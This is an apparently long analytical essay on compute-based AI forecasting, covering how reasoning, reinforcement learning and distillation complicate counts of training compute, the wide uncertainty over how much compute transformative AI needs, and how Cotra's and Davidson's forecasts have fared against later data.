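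The extra computation a reasoning model uses to answer questions can cancel out the computation it saved in training. As a rough example, suppose reasoning lets a model trained with 10^26 FLOP match one that would have taken 10^27, which saves 9 × 10^26. The reasoning model uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 15,000 tokens per answer, so each answer takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP. The model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have about 3.2 times as many parameters but write only 1,000 tokens per answer, which takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP. The reasoning model's extra computation would cancel out the saving after about 380 billion answers. A company with a billion users would reach that number in about a year if each user got one answer a day.

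Whether gains from reasoning training count as software progress is partly a question of definition. A reader of MIRI's study of catch-up progress objected that later models were more likely to have reasoning training. The reply was that later models were once more likely to use Transformers too, and everyone counts that as algorithmic progress. A caveat in the reply was that a reasoning model may be using inference compute in place of training compute, which would make the comparison unfair. Comparing models at a fixed number of tokens per answer would remove most of this problem.

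Developers also trade compute in the opposite direction when they train small models on extra text so that the models cost less to run. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the number of parameters, relative to the most efficient number for the training budget, has been halving about every 15 months. Some of the growth in training compute has therefore gone toward lowering the cost of answers instead of improving them.

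### Ord's exchange rates

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI scaling, has tried to estimate how much each kind of compute improves performance. He started from two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1 and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to reason with raised its score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, so going from 20 to 80 per cent that way would take about 10,000 times as much.

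Earlier work had suggested that 1,000 times as much compute at the time of use is worth about 100 times as much training. Ord combined the two results:

100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× reasoning ≈ 1,000,000× reinforcement learning

If these rates held everywhere, effective compute, E, would be

log E = log P + (2/3)·log I + (1/3)·log R + constant

where P is pretraining compute, I is compute per answer and R is reinforcement learning compute. Ord attributes the low value of R to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction for every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to find out only whether the final answer was right.

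Most counts of training compute add the FLOP together, which gives a very different result. In the table below, pretraining compute and compute per answer stay fixed while reinforcement learning compute grows.

| Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute | Effective compute on Ord's rates | Apparent efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2× | 2.0× |
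| 1 | 2 | 4.6× | 2.3× |
| 10 | 11 | 10× | 0.9× |
| 100 | 101 | 22× | 0.2× |

Although the method is the same in every row, a forecaster who divides effective compute by total compute would see software appear to improve and then get much worse, because reinforcement learning used almost none of the compute at first and most of it later.

Ord argued in October 2025 that developers would soon be unable to scale up reinforcement learning much further without a large increase in total training compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply the total by 5.5. That would leave more reasoning at the time of use as the main way to turn compute into capability, and users would pay for that reasoning with every answer.

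The evidence for these rates is limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had little data from other companies or other kinds of test. Epoch AI estimated that with the early techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's rates, tripling reinforcement learning compute is only as useful as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.4. The returns may have been high at first and fallen later, but neither estimate covers enough models to show that.

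A constant rate may not exist. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reward, and that small models level off sooner. If so, R is worth more when P is larger, and a formula that simply adds the two logarithms is wrong. Capabilities have advanced faster since Ord wrote, which is evidence against an early slowdown. OpenAI's recent gains in pretraining may partly explain the faster progress.

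### The teacher's compute

With distillation, a developer can leave out most of the relevant compute without misreporting anything. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute, an apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency. But training it this way required BERT, so the two together took 103 per cent of BERT's compute to produce a slightly worse model.

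Distillation saves compute overall when one teacher trains many students. If ten models share the compute used to train BERT, each accounts for 10 per cent of it plus 3 per cent for its own training, or about an eighth of BERT's total. This helps a company that wants a range of models for little compute, but a forecaster still can't use it to work out when someone could have trained the teacher.

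Running the teacher also takes compute. Training a student with N_s parameters on D tokens takes 6·N_s·D FLOP, and generating those tokens with a teacher of N_t parameters takes about 2·N_t·D. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on it. Generating answers that the developer then discards takes additional compute.

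In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says he thinks distillation is the main reason that running a model of a given quality gets about three times cheaper each year. Distillation trains small models on the outputs of larger ones, so the small models improve as the largest ones do. The argument is about the cost of running models, but small models also take less compute to train. A trend in the smallest model that passes a test may therefore partly reflect growth in the compute used to train the largest models.

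A model's reasoning at the time of use, or inference, can also become part of training through distillation. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that a laboratory uses as part of a larger training programme. A developer can have a model think for a long time about hard problems, train its successor to give the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, by training a network to predict the moves that a slow search had chosen.

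Outsiders cannot see how much the laboratories do this with language models, but it is becoming cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average is a factor of 27 if one score threshold, which o1's very high price distorts, is excluded.

Whether to count the teacher model's compute depends on the question, as does the choice between the catch-up and frontier rates of software progress. Forecasters can leave it out when predicting the progress of followers who can copy the teacher's answers, but not when predicting the first model to reach a capability.

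### Hooker's case against compute as a guide

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker applied this to rules that single out models by their training compute, and argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) extends the argument to AI progress in general.

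Hooker's best-known evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, according to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Hooker credits techniques that need little extra training compute, such as distillation, training on instructions, step-by-step reasoning, and letting a model look things up. Hooker adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining error, while many specific skills improve irregularly.

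But these comparisons use model size, not training compute. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but, by the 6ND rule, used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM trained on only about 0.37 trillion tokens, so Llama 3 8B used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. Some of the apparent loosening comes from developers training small models on more data.

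A defender of effective compute can accept the rest of Hooker's argument, because later models should need less compute for the same capability, and the efficiency multiplier records that. This answer works less well if much of the improvement comes from techniques whose value varies by task, or from changes in how people run a model, such as letting it look things up or think for longer. Hooker's argument is strongest against anyone who uses raw training FLOP as a proxy for capability, as regulators do when they set a fixed compute threshold.

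### Does total compute still track capability?

Defenders also reply that forecasters have been counting too little of the compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total capacity grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users.

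If half of OpenAI's average computing capacity in 2025 went to research and development, and those chips ran at a third of their top speed, they would have performed about 5 × 10^27 FLOP that year, roughly ten times as much as the largest known training run. If this research and development is counted, GPT-5 took much more compute to produce than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

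Ruiloba Portilla tested a narrower version of the reply, grouping models by training compute and comparing their scores at different reasoning budgets. Models with more training compute scored higher at every budget. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure is slightly more favourable to reasoning than Ord's 1.5.

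Extra reasoning also stopped helping after a certain point in every period Ruiloba Portilla studied, which suggests it can't replace training indefinitely. Training mattered more on some tests than others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On a scientific coding test, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from each increase in reasoning, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer service tasks.

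This is good evidence that training compute still matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because models trained with more of it may also have had better data and better developers. The training compute figures for most closed models are estimates, and the tests mostly cover science, mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers.

Pachocki defends the central place of pretraining on different grounds. He thinks the many techniques developers add later mostly harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, pretraining error might track progress better than total FLOP. Kaplan agrees that forecasting a model's strength after pretraining is useful, but points out that such a forecast misses everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

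A forecaster who adds up all the compute, including experiments, and then multiplies by the full efficiency trend counts the experiments' results twice, because the better methods that experiments produce already raise the efficiency multiplier. Whitfill and colleagues avoid this by treating experimental compute as a cause of algorithmic progress.

The FLOP is also a poor unit for measuring reasoning during use, because memory and the links between chips often limit speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Counting only arithmetic would have missed more than a third of the growth in agent capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale.

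### Data that would test the reply

Developers already have most of the numbers needed to settle this. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on them to publish the training compute of each model. That would show whether GPT-6 really used more than GPT-4.5, but a single total would hide the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A full test would also need:

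- separate FLOP counts for pretraining and reinforcement learning, including failed attempts
- the compute used to generate training data, and the identity of any teacher model
- scores at several reasoning budgets, with the cost of each answer
- the compute used for experiments in each quarter

A forecaster could then estimate the exchange rates from models released up to 2025, fix them, and predict the scores of later models. The defenders' case would be stronger if the weighted total predicted those scores better than training compute and a time trend. If the exchange rates had to change with every release, forecasters could fit the total to any result, as they can with an efficiency multiplier calculated afterwards.

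A laboratory could run a cleaner test by giving base models of several sizes different amounts of reinforcement learning, then scoring each at several reasoning budgets. This would show directly whether reinforcement learning helps larger models more. Forethought warns that even this test would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning follows many choices about data and earlier training, any of which could affect the result. Its main benefit may also appear on tasks unlike those a model has practised, and no one has proposed a clear way to measure that.

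## Whether compute is worth tracking when the requirement is unknown by many orders of magnitude

Even if forecasters agreed on which FLOP to count, they would still need to know how many FLOP advanced AI requires. A known growth rate gives no date if nobody knows the threshold, as Yudkowsky's joke law about the falling IQ needed to destroy the world illustrates.

Estimates of the threshold vary widely. The medians of Cotra's anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, and Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, point out that her full distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier estimated that rerunning evolution alone would take between 10^38 and 10^51 FLOP. In a comment reprinted in *Biological Anchors*, Charlie Steiner argued that the evidence for hardware's importance was compatible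 with software changing AI's hardware needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### An unknown distance at a known speed

Suppose someone believes that the requirement lies within the next twelve orders of magnitude and thinks each order equally likely. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it covers one order a year and has a one in twelve chance, or 8.3 per cent, of reaching the requirement in the first year. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, about what Cotra assumed, it covers 0.56 of an order and the chance is 4.6 per cent.

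Now suppose six orders pass without success. The remaining belief covers only six orders, so the chance for the next year rises to 17 per cent at tenfold growth and 9 per cent at 3.6-fold growth. In general,

chance in the next year = g / (W − x)

where g is the number of orders covered per year, W the width of the range and x the number of orders already crossed.

The growth rate is therefore informative even when the threshold is unknown. This doesn't depend on the even spread. If the requirement is G orders of magnitude away and compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the wait is G/g years, so it is 1.8 times as long at 3.6-fold annual growth as at tenfold growth, whatever G is. Someone who learned that Yudkowsky's minimum IQ was falling twice as fast as they thought should be more worried, even though they still couldn't name the year.

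The percentages themselves depend heavily on the spread and its end points.

| Belief about the requirement | First year, 10× growth | First year, 3.6× growth | After six orders, 10× growth | After six orders, 3.6× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 12 orders | 8.3% | 4.6% | 17% | 9% |
| Even over 20 orders | 5.0% | 2.8% | 7% | 4% |
| Even over 12 orders, with a 20% chance that no amount is enough | 6.7% | 3.7% | 11% | 6% |
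| Bell curve centred six orders away, with a standard deviation of three | 2.6% | 1.2% | 26% | 15% |

The faster growth rate gives about twice the chance of success in every row, but at the same growth rate, the chance after six orders of magnitude varies from 7 to 26 per cent across rows. The first row also implies that success is certain in the twelfth year if it hasn't come sooner, but only because the range has a hard upper limit.

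Even our current place in the range is uncertain. The largest known run used about 3.2 orders of magnitude more physical compute than GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. If efficiency tripled each year from 2020 to mid-2025, better methods add 2.4 orders, for a total of 5.6. The total is 4.1 if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year and 7.1 if it grew sixfold. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the twelve orders above GPT-3. If it hasn't been reached already, the chance of reaching it in the following year is about 11 per cent at the lower total and 30 per cent at the higher.

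Under the formula, a failure also rules out only amounts of compute up to the one tried. Barnett and Besiroglu warn against this because someone who learns that 10^25 FLOP wasn't enough should also become more doubtful about slightly larger amounts. They therefore smooth the update, which lowers the chance of success just after a failure.

### Fixed inputs and false confidence

Forecasters can also be overconfident about the growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's model had too little uncertainty because it used single values for the rates at which computing prices fall and algorithms improve. Hobbhahn wanted probability distributions that could change over time.

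Suppose the compute requirement is about ten orders of magnitude away, with a standard deviation of two orders. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the chance of reaching the requirement within ten years is 1.3 per cent. If the forecaster allows a one-in-five probability that growth will be tenfold a year instead, the chance rises to 11 per cent. Most of that 11 per cent comes from the possibility that the preferred growth rate is wrong, which a model with one fixed rate leaves out.

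Alexander thinks Hobbhahn was right. Cotra published tools that let readers change the inputs, but her sensitivity analysis still gave less than a 10 per cent chance of AI arriving as early as the median forecast in 2026. Alexander suggests that a formal analysis with distributions might have shown how much depended on algorithmic progress, the input Cotra had spent the least time on.

The choice of anchor mattered surprisingly little to Cotra's median. When Alexander kept only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the estimate barely changed. In 2022 he had changed the anchors' weights, cut the spending limit tenfold and adjusted several growth rates, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. These results are less reassuring than they seem, because some of those changes offset each other, as do the highest and lowest anchors. Someone who trusted only the evolution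 anchor would still have concluded that AI probably wasn't coming this century.

### Bounding the date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts much of the objection. He agrees that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from the single brute-force training run that Cotra's calculation describes, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He contrasts Cotra's framework with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. The framework leaves out influences that will clearly matter, such as the difficulty of assembling training data and environments, so it can't pinpoint a year. Karnofsky uses it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend.

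| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks where a single attempt takes a huge amount of computation, and that by 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60 to 65 per cent, but lowered it to 50 because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

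The bounding argument supports a minimum probability for 2060 but not a maximum for 2036. Karnofsky capped the 2036 probability at 50 per cent partly because he separately judged that 15 years might be too short to solve the problems with data and environments.

Yudkowsky replied that even the upper bound on the date holds only if the known route can work. If p is the chance that it can, and F(t) is the chance that compute will have passed the requirement by year t if it can, then this route contributes p × F(t) to the probability of success by year t. If p is 80 per cent, no amount of compute can raise that contribution above 80 per cent. Failures also lower p. In the table's third row, the probability that no amount of compute is enough starts at 20 per cent and rises to 33 per cent after six orders of magnitude have been tried without success.

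The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy noted that the bound doesn't require today's method to work if, as defenders argued in 2021, researchers soon find the best algorithm for whatever compute they have. AI would then match the brain at the same level of compute if the brain also uses the best algorithm, and sooner if it uses a worse one. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection to the GPT design, but it assumes that new ideas will arrive on time, which he doubts.

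### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo tried to make the requirement easier to judge by asking what people could build with a given amount of compute. Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* imagines that computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that used 10^23 FLOP in reality could then use 10^35, while researchers would still have only the ideas of 2020. The essay describes five things they might try:

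- a brain-sized network that learns to play thousands of video games, and also learns from the internet
- a language model with 10^17 parameters, whose copies divide up tasks and check each other's work
- simulated evolution in a virtual world designed to reward intelligence
- automated engineering, in which a program tests vast numbers of designs in detailed simulations
- simulated brains, built roughly from a scan and improved over 100,000 generations

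Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 90 per cent chance of appearing by the end of 2020 in this scenario, while Cotra's distribution implied about 50 per cent. By Kokotajlo's calculation, raising her figure to 80 per cent would have brought her median forward by roughly ten years, so the requirement matters when the growth rate is as slow as she assumed.

If each of the five projects had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 97 per cent of the time, but they could fail together. Kokotajlo later noted that the language model and the game-playing network would probably both fail if scaling laws broke down. For simulated evolution to succeed, it would have to take a million times less compute than Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP.

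Most of the readers' objections concerned things other than compute. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that running the brain project on a worm with 302 neurons would cost about $3, so its supporters needed to explain why nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each cell individually, but agreed that the brain project was the least promising of the five. Faster computers also don't supply missing experimental data. An aerospace engineer wrote that simulations in that field often lack good data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity.

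Carlsmith put 25 per cent on six extra orders of magnitude being enough and 65 per cent on twelve, which leaves 40 per cent for the second six and 35 per cent for more than twelve. If the first six orders aren't enough and compute grows tenfold a year, the chance of reaching the requirement averages 8.9 per cent a year over the next six years, about half what the even spread gives. Cotra, Carlsmith and Kokotajlo had much the same evidence, and their answers still ranged from 50 to 90 per cent. The thought experiment gives them a clear question to disagree about, but it doesn't measure anything.

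It is also unclear how fast compute will cross the twelve orders of magnitude. The AI researcher Abram Demski raised an older trend of about eight orders in five decades, a rate at which the crossing would take 75 years. Redwood Research's median guess is six orders, half the range, in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. However, AI that can do that research might already count as transformative.

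### Deriving the requirement from a scaling law

Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to replace these judgements with a calculation. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if a judge can't tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. They measure how hard the two are to tell apart by k, the average amount of output a judge must see to distinguish them reliably. In their chess example, a model with a k of 250 moves would be very hard to distinguish from a grandmaster, since most games end sooner.

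For text, k follows from the model's prediction error. The part of the error above the floor, L − E, equals the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence needs about 1.76 units of evidence on average. People miss most of the clues, so the formula includes a slowdown factor, s:

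k = 1.76·s / (L − E)

Epoch AI put s at about 53 and gave k an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. At that midpoint, the model's error must be within 0.0044 of the floor. Reaching that level takes about 5 × 10^34 FLOP with Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law. By the same formula, Chinchilla's text would fool a judge for about 410 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

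The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses for k and s. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the compute required grows as k/s raised to the power 1/α + 1/β, or about 6.5. Requiring the model to fool the judge for ten times as long therefore takes about three million times the compute. Epoch AI took its ranges for k and s from internal polls. The range for k alone corresponds to 13 orders of magnitude of compute, and the range for s, from about 10 to 290, corresponds to nearly ten. The method therefore leaves the requirement about as uncertain as Cotra did.

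The calculation also requires about 5 × 10^18 tokens of training text, roughly 16,000 times the estimated stock of usable public text, so nobody could follow this route as described, however much compute they had. The scaling law comes from internet text rather than scientific papers, and the calculation extends it about ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run at the time. Convergence Analysis, a research group, adds that Epoch AI later tried to replicate the law and found inconsistencies in the published data.

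The answer is only an upper bound even if the scaling law holds, so Epoch AI moved every estimate closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. This lowers a bound of 10^35 to roughly 10^32, a thousandfold reduction based on judgement. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) calls the output a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which fairly describes what the mathematics can support.

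Epoch AI's simulation gave transformative AI a 57 per cent chance by 2030, 85 per cent by 2050 and 91 per cent by 2100. It partly meets Hobbhahn's criticism because it draws different growth rates for each simulated future. But when Convergence Analysis changed the parameters k and s to other values that seemed reasonable, the median arrival date moved decades later. Changes in the other direction brought it no earlier than 2025, mainly because the model accounts for transformative AI not having arrived yet. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in a forecasting tournament differed substantially from Epoch AI on investment and algorithmic progress, but the tournament had no forecasts of the compute requirement to compare.

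### Observations that would narrow the range

One advantage of the Direct Approach is that researchers can replace some of its guesses with measurements. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time, asking them to stop once they are 90 per cent sure whether a person wrote it, and rewarding them for speed and accurate confidence. Comparing their results with an ideal judge's would give s. If this narrowed the range for s from thirtyfold to threefold, s would contribute about three orders of magnitude to the uncertainty instead of nearly ten. To learn which values of k make sense, researchers could apply the Direct Approach to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then compare the predicted bounds with the compute it took to master each game.

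Capabilities that fall short of transformative AI may narrow the range of possible compute requirements faster. Cotra's anchors differ largely in the length of the tasks a model must learn to handle. Alexander considers the anchor with a horizon of seconds ruled out, since models already complete much longer tasks and are not yet transformative. He cites a guess by the AI Futures Project that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself.

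A forecaster could estimate the distance to a target like that from the relation between compute and task length. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fits the relation in its title to existing models. From Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, reaching a month of working time would take 1.6 more orders of magnitude of training compute, and reaching a year would take 3.2. With the exponent of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues use for effective compute, the same targets would take about 2.5 and 5 orders. Each range is far narrower than twelve orders.

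The fit is loose, though, with an R² of 0.73, and task length tracks release date more closely than training compute. The slope therefore probably reflects better methods as well as more compute. The horizons also come mostly from software tasks, so a forecaster would need similar measurements for other kinds of work, preferably from models that share a training method and differ only in compute. If task length kept rising at the same rate over another two orders of magnitude of compute, extrapolating to tasks that take a month or a year would be much more credible. If it levelled off, Yudkowsky's doubt about whether the method can get there at all would deserve more weight.

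## How forecasts built on effective compute have fared

Forecasters can now check most of the inputs behind the best-known compute forecasts, but not the predicted dates, which are all still in the future. In 2020 Cotra put the median date for transformative AI at 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Davidson's 2023 revision, which added AI that speeds up its own development, had a median of 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten, or 2040 with the settings Davidson preferred. Even an arrival in 2030 would be consistent with Cotra's original forecast, which gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031.

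### Growth in effective compute

John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), and Alexander used the results to score Cotra as well.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson, roughly | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Crox's own text gives a wider gap, with growth of about 2.5× a year in Davidson's model and about 12× in the data. On Alexander's figures, five years of growth would make effective compute about 230 times as large as Cotra's rates implied. Software accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but they left out longer training runs, which are enough to explain the rest.

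Getting spending roughly right was harder than it now looks. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum discussion that Yudkowsky started in 2025, compares Cotra's forecast with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. One commenter points out that Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's figure was therefore about 2.5 times too high, but GPT-4.5 had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2050.

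The tournament also asked about hardware prices and software efficiency. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, it gave a 35 per cent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2070. Cotra's own inputs gave 46 per cent by 2050. Her forecast was also too slow, but by much less than the superforecasters'.

### Six image classifiers

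Cotra took the software trend mainly from Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, and recorded the FLOP this took. The FLOP needed fell 44-fold over that period. On a fitted curve, it halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved about 1.7× a year.

Cotra had two other sources. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve mixed integer programs (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. Paul Christiano read Grace's six domains as showing halving times between 13 and 36 months.

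Cotra then assumed slower progress than most of this evidence suggested. Researchers in these fields could work directly on a simple benchmark, but nobody can do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Depending on the anchor, she settled on a halving time of two to three and a half years, or 1.2× to 1.4× a year. She expected many readers to want a different adjustment.

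That adjustment explains only about a third of the software error, on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate was still far below 3.0× (a halving every seven or eight months). Alexander blames the choice of AlexNet, an easy target. No other reading of Cotra's three sources would have produced the rate Epoch AI later found.

Cotra also limited how much software could reduce the compute requirement in total, to about three orders of magnitude for the medium-horizon neural network anchor. Software takes 26 years to improve that much at 1.3× a year, but a little over six at 3.0×. The table shows how this affects a simplified forecast with constant growth from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to that anchor's 3 × 10^34.

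| Physical compute | Efficiency | Date with no limit on software | Date with Cotra's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 1.3× | 2040 | 2040 |
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 2036 | 2036 |
| 2.8× | 3.0× | 2032 | 2038 |
| 3.6× | 3.0× | 2031 | 2034 |

Cotra's actual median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow. Alexander claims that correcting software progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. In this simplified version, that is true only if the limit is also removed. With the limit in place, the faster rate brings the date forward by just two years.

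### The second correction

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Epoch AI's numbers replace the original ones. But Crox made two changes, and only the first concerned growth rates.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

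For the first change, Crox had to set software growth to 3× a year indirectly, because Davidson's model calculates efficiency from the growth of research inputs. Each doubling of those inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so Crox raised input growth from 18 per cent a year to 140 per cent, or 2.4× a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

The second change cut the compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP at 2022 efficiency. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. He then applied Davidson's estimate that going from 1 to 100 per cent automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute.

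Crox acknowledges that this is uncertain. He had to infer the size of two closed models from the prices their developers charged, and he says the share of automated tasks is hard to ground in evidence. If the true share were 0.25 or 15 per cent, the date would move substantially. Better data on growth brings Davidson's date forward by five or six years. The rest of the change comes from a new judgement about the requirement, which forecasters have always found hardest to estimate.

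Crox's date of 2030 is the average across scenarios. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one in 2035 or 2036. In the aggressive scenario, AI can automate every task by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away, and this has not happened yet.

### Did one parameter fail?

Alexander thinks the structure of Cotra's forecast was good but one important number was badly wrong. Scaling laws mostly held, and better methods acted much like extra compute, as Cotra had assumed. Someone who had used the right growth rates in 2020 would have published a date that seemed startlingly early then but looks reasonable now.

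Critics answer that they had warned about this very number. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge. When his imagined forecasters mention their software trend, he suggests that they had used an adjustable number like this to arrive at a conventional forecast of 30 years.

A reader of Alexander's retrospective took the suspicion further, arguing that if social pressure had settled the answer in advance, a better software estimate would only have led Cotra to adjust something else. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because only one study of the kind she needed existed. The reader pointed out that the ten-year shift in Cotra's 2022 update did not come simply from raising the rate of software progress, and that she attributed the changes mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

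Nobody can test this suspicion from outside, and Cotra's openness about the weak spots counts against it. Kokotajlo went through her spreadsheet at the time, changed each input to the value he thought best, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start with an intuition and choose inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, two careful people used the same model and got dates 20 years apart, so its structure did little to determine the date.

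The corrected date is also unconfirmed. Alexander's evidence for 2030 is that it "matches the current vibes", and many of the forecasters behind those vibes use descendants of Cotra's model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* similarly concludes that older forecasts based on brain computation hold up well compared with what others were probably saying at the time. In 1999 Moravec moved his date for human-level AI from 2010 to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted it for the late 2020s. But Moravec's first date was wrong and the other dates haven't arrived, so this favorable assessment rests mostly on the old forecasts' agreement with new ones.

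The 3.0× for efficiency is itself an estimate. A defensible range for the period up to 2023 is 1.5× to 6× a year, and some of the gain may have come from larger training runs rather than new methods. With physical compute growing 3.6× a year, effective compute would have grown between 5.4× and 22× a year. If efficiency grew only 1.5× a year, Cotra's software rate was nearly right. Crox also allows that efficiency may not multiply compute at all but might act more like an exponent, in which case a better method would bring larger gains to developers with more compute.

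### The critics' own predictions

In the 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky called his critique of Cotra clearly correct in retrospect. He was right about the direction, since he expected AI well before 2050 and most forecasters, including Cotra, have moved to earlier dates. But he also suspected, wrongly, that the GPT design would level off soon after GPT-3.

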